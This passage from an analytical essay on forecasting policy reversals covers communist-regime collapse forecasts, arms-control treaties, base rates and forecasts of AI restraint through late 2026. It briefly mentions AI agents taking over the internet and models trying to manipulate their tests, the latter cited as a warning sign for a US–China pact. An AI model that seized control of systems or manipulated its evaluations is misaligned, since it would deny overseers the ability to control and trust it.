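State Department officials were more careful. In April 1996 they saw no serious near-term threat to the regime, and none of the experts they consulted in July 1997 thought collapse was imminent, although most thought the regime's long-term prospects were poor. Straub blamed the bolder forecasts on wishful thinking. Another likely cause is that the forecasters used Eastern Europe as their reference class, although North Korea had no Soviet garrison to lose and its leaders never hesitated to use force.

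China had looked close to a political opening a few years earlier. In May 1989 up to a million people filled central Beijing, and crowds stopped the first troops who came to enforce martial law. Some foreign press reports suggested that the hard-line premier, Li Peng, was about to fall. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the city, killing at least several hundred people. The Beijing crowds were more than ten times the size of the one that marched through Leipzig that October, so a forecaster who went by turnout would have thought a reversal more likely in China than in East Germany.

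Forecasters kept predicting the end of Chinese Communist Party rule. The lawyer Gordon Chang wrote in 2001 that the People's Republic had five years left, perhaps ten. When the ten years were up, he moved the date to 2012. Amalrik's forecast of the Soviet collapse was about as specific and also missed its date, but people remember it as prophecy because the Soviet Union did collapse.

In 1992 five communist one-party states remained: China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. All five were still communist one-party states ten years later. A forecaster who had given each a 50% chance of falling in that time would have expected two or three to fall and, if the cases were independent, would have put the chance that none would at about 3%. Nobody seems to have recorded a full set of such forecasts, so we can't say how common it was to overestimate the chance of collapse. But it was an easy mistake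 to make after 1989, because the weakest governments had already fallen.

### Agreements that failed, and one that a signatory broke

**The Baruch Plan.** In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for the State Department that would put all dangerous atomic work under a United Nations authority. The authority would own the uranium and the plants that processed it, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find every indication that the drafters believed it could work.

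Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN that June, had made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. By then American officials had lost whatever hope they had of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

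Public hopes were also uncertain. In October 1945 polls, 67% of Americans wanted the leading powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. According to Old Magazine Articles, the editor of the Gallup Poll wrote that within a year of Japan's defeat almost nobody thought Russia would cooperate.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Moscow would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a mortal threat, and Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945. They doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. Their judgement benefits from hindsight, and they warn that this is one case, whose outcome a single large shock might have changed. But a well-informed forecaster in the summer of 1946 would also have given the plan very low odds. The plan failed even though the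 American bomb was less than a year old and the aim was to prevent an entrenched policy rather than reverse one.

**Reykjavik.** Hardly anyone expected Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to come close to an agreement when they met in Iceland in October 1986, at what their governments had described as preparation for a later summit. Over two days they discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and abolishing them in ten, and at one point both said they would be willing to get rid of all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining research on Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

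Settling the one disputed word at Reykjavik would not by itself have secured abolition. The two sides had not agreed on which weapons to abolish, and a deal would still have had to get past the American military, the Senate and alarmed European allies such as Margaret Thatcher. A forecaster who learned exactly what the leaders had said should have raised the odds of abolition by 1996 a little and the odds of a smaller deal a lot. Fourteen months later the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

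**Biological weapons.** The United States abruptly ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, after more than 25 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

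A forecaster who in 1970 gave a 90% chance that the Soviet Union would sign a ban on biological weapons by 1975 would have looked accurate. A 90% forecast that it would stop making them would also have looked accurate for years, although production continued in secret. Secrecy made this reversal appear to have happened when it had not, whereas in South Africa it hid a real nuclear disarmament.

**Climate treaties.** Climate negotiators copied the sequence that had worked for ozone, a general convention (1992) followed by a protocol with binding limits (Kyoto, 1997). Kyoto required industrial countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Five months before it was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries, as Kyoto did. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

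Governments then set a deadline of December 2009, at a meeting in Copenhagen, for agreeing a successor. The UN ran a campaign called "Seal the Deal", but a month before the meeting leaders conceded that it would not produce a binding treaty, and they left with a voluntary accord. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. The campaign's optimism was partly advocacy and shouldn't be scored as a forecast. The decision to copy the ozone treaty was closer to a forecast, because it assumed that the treaty's success was typical. In that case, the industry could profit from selling replacements for the chemicals being phased out.

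### Working out a base rate

These cases give a rough yearly rate. The table lists eight proposals since 1945 to ban or halt something that at least one great power valued, either a weapon or an activity needed to develop or make one. For each proposal, the years at risk run from when it was first seriously made until governments signed a treaty, or until 2026 if they never did.

| Proposal | Proposed | Signed | Years at risk |
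|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic weapons | 1946 | – | 80 |
| End to all nuclear tests | 1954 | 1996 | 42 |
| Ban on missile defences, apart from a few sites | 1967 | 1972 | 5 |
| Ban on biological weapons | 1969 | 1972 | 3 |
| Ban on chemical weapons | 1969 | 1993 | 24 |
| Ban on anti-satellite weapons | 1978 | – | 48 |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987 | 6 |
| End to making uranium and plutonium for bombs | 1993 | – | 33 |

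Five treaties in 241 years at risk is a rate of 2.1% a year, which compounds to a 19% chance that a proposal becomes a treaty within ten years. Small changes to the definition alter this estimate substantially.

| What counts | Successes | Years at risk | Yearly rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed treaty | 5 | 241 | 2.1% | 19% |
| A treaty that took legal effect | 4 | 271 | 1.5% | 14% |
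| The same, with biological weapons counted as a failure | 3 | 325 | 0.9% | 9% |
| A signed treaty, counting only years of active talks | 5 | about 50 | 10% | 65% |
| Atomic weapons alone | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |

The second row excludes the test ban because the ban has never taken legal effect. The third row is harsh if Russia has complied with the biological weapons ban since 1992, as it says it has. The zero rate in the last row is not believable. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/91, or 11%, over the next ten years.

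The rates also depend on the start dates. American officials had already suggested an end to making bomb material in 1956, and counting from then instead of 1993 lowers the first rate from 2.1% to 1.8% a year. Even if every entry is right, five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Assuming a constant rate, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.8% a year, or from 7% to 39% over ten years.

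The biggest increase comes from counting only the years in which governments were negotiating. This distinction is useful to forecasters because a proposal under serious negotiation has much better odds than one that exists only in speeches. But governments tend to keep talking when they expect to succeed, so opening talks on an unpopular proposal would not necessarily give it a 65% chance.

The rate also varied. Governments signed two of the five treaties in 1972 and the other three between 1987 and 1996, all during spells of better relations between Washington and Moscow. The signings were linked events, like the independence of the French colonies in 1960.

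All these figures rely on cases chosen by someone who already knew the outcomes, and successful treaties are easier to remember than proposals that went nowhere. Zaidi and Dafoe, for instance, mention failed schemes for the international control of aviation between 1920 and 1945. Adding those 25 years lowers the first rate only from 2.1% to 1.9%, but there may be dozens of other forgotten failures, and counting them all would lower it much more.

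### Could a model have picked out the reversals?

A base rate gives every country or proposal the same odds. A statistical model is meant to improve on this by using measurable facts to identify the likely cases.

The best-known attempt to forecast political instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts 141 episodes of instability, mainly civil wars and collapses of democracy, in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, a rate of 1.9% a year. The model uses four facts about a country two years earlier: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. In a sample of 117 onsets and 351 stable cases matched by region and year, it correctly classified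 just over 80% of each.

They then asked how well an analyst would have done from 1995 to 2004 by using the model to forecast each year with only earlier data and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%, but only 7% of its flags were followed by instability. The flags were still informative, since instability followed only 0.3% of unflagged cases. Always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model, but would have missed every onset.

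Accuracy on the matched sample is easy to misread because a quarter of its cases were onsets of instability, a far higher share than in the real world. In that sample, 87% of the cases in the model's highest-risk tenth became unstable, compared with only about 11% in the 1995–2004 test.

The model has a more basic limit in forecasting peaceful reversals. Goldstone and colleagues left out peaceful transitions to democracy, such as Spain's after Franco and several in Eastern Europe, so a warning before one would have counted as a false alarm. Full autocracies were among the most stable regimes in the data, while the odds of instability were 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitter factional politics. The model would therefore have been right to rate North Korea as fairly stable in the 1990s, but it would have had the same basis for rating East Germany as stable in 1988.

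Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and that it did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, which makes forecasting harder for any method that learns from past cases.

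Other researchers have tried to predict mass nonviolent uprisings, which are closer to the events of 1989. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, compared models based on grievances, modernization, the resources of protest movements and political opportunity. The political opportunity model did best, but forecasts for 2011 and 2012 had mixed results. Chenoweth and Ulfelder suggest that such models give too little weight to people's choices relative to structural conditions.

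Better algorithms helped, but unarmed conflict remained harder to predict than armed conflict. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) trained eight machine-learning methods on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on the following four years. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case with a conflict than to one without, so guessing would score 50%. Their best models reached 97.8% for armed conflict and 82.9% for unarmed conflict. Part of the difference may be that the models predicted whether a conflict would be under way, and civil wars tend to continue from one year to the next.

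Few researchers publish forecasts of this kind before the events. One group did so for genocides and politically motivated mass killings in 2011–2015, and Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) scored the forecasts. They caught between a third and a half of the cases and correctly identified about 90% of the countries where none occurred. Goldstone and colleagues reported catching 86% of cases in a test done after the events, but those events were of a different kind and more common than mass killing.

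Newer work does better over very short periods. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) covers the 2024 uprising that drove out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Its best model explained nearly 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity. The main signals were the visibility of repression, the momentum of the protests and the number of deaths, none of which existed before the uprising began. Such a model could help predict whether crowds will grow once people are in the streets, but it could not have predicted the uprising in January 2024.

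*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a platform that shows machine forecasts to human forecasters so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. The machines need a lot of past data, which exist for share prices and, to some extent, for protests and civil wars. But for treaties that halt a valued weapon, there are only five successes in eighty years, two of them signed within seven weeks of each other.

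## Forecasts of AI restraint and the events of 2026

Forecasters have only five comparable treaties in eighty years to draw on, so many have estimated the odds of AI restraint directly. Forecasting platforms have published such estimates since at least 2024. In 2026 companies and governments began doing some of what those forecasts described, but few of the forecasts can be scored yet.

People use "restraint", "pause" and "slowdown" for at least four outcomes. Company leaders can publicly call for a slowdown, which binds nobody. A company can set a voluntary limit on its own work and drop it at any time. A government can impose a binding national limit by law or order. Several states can make a verified agreement, in which each can check that the others comply.

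Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) describe a possible verified agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or makes cheating harder to detect, and would verify compliance in several ways. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist.

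### Odds of an agreement between states

The longest series of forecasts concerns a treaty between the United States and China. In October 2024, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 1% chance of this before 2025, 20% before 2030, 30% before 2035 and 37% before 2040. Any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" would count. By August 2025, when 140 people had taken part, the forecasts had fallen to 16% before 2030 and 25% before 2035. In July 2025, the forecast on a nearly identical question about both countries signing such a treaty, Metaculus (2024), was 19% before 2030.

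On a narrower question, 49 forecasters on Metaculus in June 2026 gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

The strictest wording comes from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Its question resolves yes if, before 1 January 2034, an international agreement or coordinated national policies, backed by serious enforcement, halt the training or deployment of frontier AI systems above some threshold. Voluntary guidelines do not count. In March 2026 traders gave this a 23% chance.

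| What has to happen | Forecast made | Deadline | Probability | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Oct. 2024 | Before 2030 | 20% | 4.2% |
| US and China sign such a treaty | July 2025 | Before 2030 | 19% | 4.6% |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | Aug. 2025 | Before 2030 | 16% | 3.9% |
| The same | Aug. 2025 | Before 2035 | 25% | 3.0% |
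| An enforced international moratorium | Mar. 2026 | Before 2034 | 23% | 3.3% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | Before 2029 | 9% | 3.6% |

The last column converts each probability to a yearly rate, assuming the rate is constant. The results are suspiciously similar. A treaty that only required the two countries to report their largest training runs to each other would satisfy the first question, while the Manifold market requires governments to stop the training and enforce the halt. The second event should be much rarer, yet its yearly rate is almost as high. Forecasters may have been answering a vaguer question, such as whether governments will ever do something serious about AI. Two other factors may also explain some of the similarity. Manifold counts coordinated national policies even without a treaty, and prices for unlikely events with distant deadlines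 tend to be too high.

Forecasters also changed their minds very little. Their estimate of the chance of a treaty before 2030 fell from 20% to 16% between October 2024 and August 2025, but at a constant yearly rate, the passage of time alone would have lowered it to 17%. All these figures predate September 2026, so they do not show how forecasters reacted to that autumn's events.

### Odds of a national restriction

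The best forecasts of binding national action come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked forecasters between 19 May and 10 June when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

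Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been released. If it had counted, the 25% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.56.

Forecasters who expected late restrictions had argued that governments usually regulate how products are used after release, and that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary. The June order fits the first argument. Those who expected early restrictions had taken Anthropic's decision to withhold a model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act.

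The next case is harder to classify. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Although the request was not an order, OpenAI may have seen little difference, having just watched a rival lose access to its customers. If the survey's organizers count the request, an event that the median expert gave a 25% chance of happening by 2028 will have happened in 2026.

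Orrery's *The market moved* reports that bettors on Polymarket also saw a chance of the June order being repeated. In July, the market's price implied a 31% chance that the US government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so one or two people could have set that price.

### Odds of a company pause

Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied a Metaculus question. It would resolve yes if, before 1 January 2026, at least one of the three companies announced a pause of any length on all training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons. Traders put the chance at 4% in February 2025 and 12% in May. No company announced such a pause that year.

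On 10 October 2026, after the events of September, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The outlet wrote that people had considered such a pause fringe a few months earlier.

The headline does not define "pause", which could mean stopping all training, stopping one run or postponing a run that has not started. These have very different probabilities.

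### Nine hours on 12 September

Nobody seems to have published a probability that the heads of the leading AI companies would call for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how they did so on a Saturday. At 10 a.m. in New York, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of AI. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

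*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

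Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with badges and laptops can report what a company is doing but do not limit it. The endorsements were therefore a public call to slow down, with some voluntary oversight.

The quick succession of endorsements looks like a cascade, in which each one makes the next safer. But the four men were also under the same pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about human extinction, members of Congress were demanding action, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. The four might have acted in much the same way if each had been responding separately to that week's news.

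The call was less of a break with the past than the coverage suggested. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In August 2026 OpenAI had said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, although the model was out by October. The companies are not states, and none had spent a decade defending a policy of racing, so the events of 12 September do not count as a reversal under the definition used here.

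### The objections

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

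Amodei had partly conceded the point about adversaries. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals, chiefly those linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead is short. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported had scored ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best public models on one independent index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it about three months behind the best public American models in early December. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer.

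Sacks's other charge, that the companies only wanted rules for their competitors, can be tested by whether they slow themselves down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that they would, including competition, profit and pushback from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait.

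Amodei ranked possible international agreements on AI by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while letting each side keep its deterrent. A forecaster who gives one probability for "an international agreement on AI" is averaging over all three.

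### What governments and companies did next

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the dialogue nor the channel places limits on AI.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, less than two weeks after ABC News had listed his pushback among the obstacles. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal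 safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments concern oversight, and a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as before.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this. Without a written commitment there is nothing to verify, so the talks amounted to a public call by two governments.

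On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. The rest of its research continued (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

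This voluntary limit partly answers Sacks's dare, eleven weeks late. Anthropic also gave up little, since six weeks is about half of Raschka's three months and the company did not withdraw any product.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. OpenAI had not yet adopted a limit, so this too was a public call. It had taken one concrete step in October, when it stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, but that limits how it trains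 a model, not how capable the model becomes.

| Date | Event | Outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept. | Amodei's essay and three endorsements | Public call |
| Sept. | US–China dialogue | None of the four |
| 29 Sept. | White House Accord | None of the four; voluntary oversight |
| Oct. | OpenAI ends training on the live internet | Voluntary limit on method |
| Nov. | Trump–Xi talks | Public call |
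| 30 Nov. | OpenAI's proposed limits | Public call |
| 30 Nov. | Anthropic delays pretraining | Voluntary limit, at least six weeks |
| 3 Dec. | Deadline for auditors | None of the four; voluntary oversight |

None of these events produced a binding national limit or a verified agreement. Anthropic did propose a bill in October that could block a model that might kill 50 or more people, and its policy chief had already called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

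### What can be scored

Anthropic very probably did not pause in October. It was still planning to begin pretraining its next model in November, and it announced the delay a month after the Polymarket deadline. The contract should therefore have settled as "no".

| Forecast | Made | Probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty before 2025 | Oct. 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
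| Company pause before 2026 | Feb. 2025 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| The same | May 2025 | 12% | No | 0.0144 |
| Anthropic pauses in October 2026 | 10 Oct. 2026 | 40% | Very probably no | 0.16 |

None of the three events happened, so the forecasts were, if anything, too high. But even if the probabilities of 1%, 12% and 40% had been exactly right, there was about a 52% chance that none of the events would happen. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether forecasters underrate or overrate AI restraint.

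The Polymarket price still looks too high. It implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause within three weeks, at a time when a pause was constantly in the news. At the same daily rate, the chance of a pause by 30 November would have been 71%.

Someone who bought the contract might reply that Anthropic did stop something on 30 November and that the price was only a month early. Whether the delay counts as a pause depends on the Metaculus definition, which requires a company to pause all training runs above a certain size. A strict judge would say that Anthropic only postponed one run, but a lenient judge could say that the next model's run would have been its largest, so Anthropic had paused everything of that size.

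The same ambiguity affects the older forecasts. If the Manifold traders' forecasts of 4% and 12% were extended to the end of November 2026 at a constant rate, they would become about 8% and 27%. Their Brier scores would then be 0.85 and 0.53 under the lenient reading, and 0.006 and 0.07 under the strict one. Whether the delay is evidence that forecasters underrate restraint therefore depends on the definition used.

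### Todd's review of AI forecasts

A much larger set of AI forecasts did turn out too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal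 validation could take several years. If the solution holds, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86.

Nearly all these forecasts concern capabilities and revenue, so they are weak evidence about restraint. Progress in AI had been following a trend, and Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he did not know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last. Forecasters of a treaty have no such trend to extrapolate. The errors are also linked, because anyone who expected slow progress would have forecast too low on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics at once.

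Todd's review also includes correct forecasts of little change. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Forecasters were therefore too cautious about the technology but roughly right about how quickly the wider economy would respond to it. Government policy may be more like the economy than the technology.

Underestimating AI could still have distorted forecasts of restraint. Someone who expected dangerous capabilities in 2035 had little reason to expect governments to act before 2030. But faster progress also gives whoever is ahead more to lose by slowing down, so it is unclear whether the error made these forecasts too low or too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help settle this. Its experts estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, but its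 summary doesn't give separate dates for government restrictions under slow and rapid progress.

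## Turning the historical record into a probability of international AI restraint

This section estimates the probability of a verified limit on AI by the end of 2031, five years from now. A verified limit here means a written agreement between the United States and China that caps the development of the most capable systems and lets each country check the other's compliance. Nothing the two governments did in the autumn of 2026 came close to this, so the estimate must start from how similar policy changes have happened before.

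### Which historical mechanisms are present

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower progress so that safety research could catch up, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*. Signing with 1,300 colleagues is safer than signing alone, just as marching in Leipzig was safer in a larger crowd. The employees' concern is now public, so forecasters can already take it into account, but officials' views are still hidden. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether senior people in Washington or Beijing privately favour a limit and are waiting for someone else to speak first, or whether none of them favours one.

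Secret talks are just as hard to rule out, since a denial from Washington or Beijing, like Pretoria's in the 1980s, would barely change the odds that they are happening. The two governments do have an open dialogue on AI, but it is easy to mistake for bargaining. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a useful dialogue as an exchange of risk assessments and methods, and "not a negotiation at all".

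Imitation helped colonies gain independence, since each success made the next one easier. It works less well for AI, because a country gains more from racing ahead when its rival pauses. However, Chinese companies train models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, which American intelligence agencies consider the core of the Chinese strategy. If the agencies are right, slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China too, whether or not Beijing agreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, according to an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

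The ozone treaty became easier when DuPont saw that it could sell replacements for CFCs, and DuPont expected a limit to raise its prices. AI companies have no replacement for a better model. The nearest equivalent is to keep selling their existing models and save the cost of training the next one. That might suit a company that is falling behind, but the leading company would lose its advantage as others caught up and prices fell.

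An AI treaty could make only partial use of terms that reward joining. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked because each new member made staying out more costly for the rest. An AI treaty would need both the United States and China, so it could not build up pressure on either of them this way, although a trade ban could bring in other countries later. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has used much of the threat of cutting off trade. It could still offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

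### The case for a pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments can disagree on privacy, censorship and military use as long as they agree that neither gains from losing control of AI or from a biological or cyber catastrophe. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps in development to slow or stop when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a speed limit. The signs could include a fast rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or models trying to manipulate their tests. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each government is better off complying.

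The economist Li Gan works out how much detection that takes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. With s as the chance that cheating succeeds, a country complies if

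2.5 ≥ 3.2s + 1.0(1 − s)

This holds when s is at most 68%, so inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That requires much less than trust or near-certain detection. At that threshold, a country that cheated would get away with it about two times in three.

Physical evidence makes detection easier. *From Particles to Policy (2026)*, a study of how states might coordinate on cooling the climate, attributes much of the ozone treaty's success to limits on the production and consumption of specific chemicals, which governments could measure directly. For AI, governments could measure computing power instead. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. A 2023 study by Baker, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance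 Research* (2025), concludes that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early.

Rivals can reach agreements despite mutual suspicion. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that adversaries sign nothing while each is sure the other would cheat, but may risk an agreement with strict monitoring once they become unsure. Political upheaval in the rival country can create that uncertainty. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and three months later the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A forecaster who treats every sign of doubt as evidence against a deal would therefore sometimes be wrong.

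### The case against

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the strongest objection, that countries can share a fear and still fail to agree on terms. He criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections cannot resolve this disagreement over terms, because they only show each side whether the other is complying.

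He also doubts that either government could carry out an agreement. An American president would need the cooperation of private companies, Congress and the courts, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily, but its system is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without exposing the inspected country to attack. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

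AI fits this pattern badly. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, and an inspector who can see that may also learn the methods that give a company its lead. Plan A avoids this problem by having companies publish their research, but publishing also gives up their lead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips, and research leaves far less physical evidence.

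Some sceptics of arms control expect weak enforcement even when monitoring works. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States tends to protect the arms control process and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives this some support, since the United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

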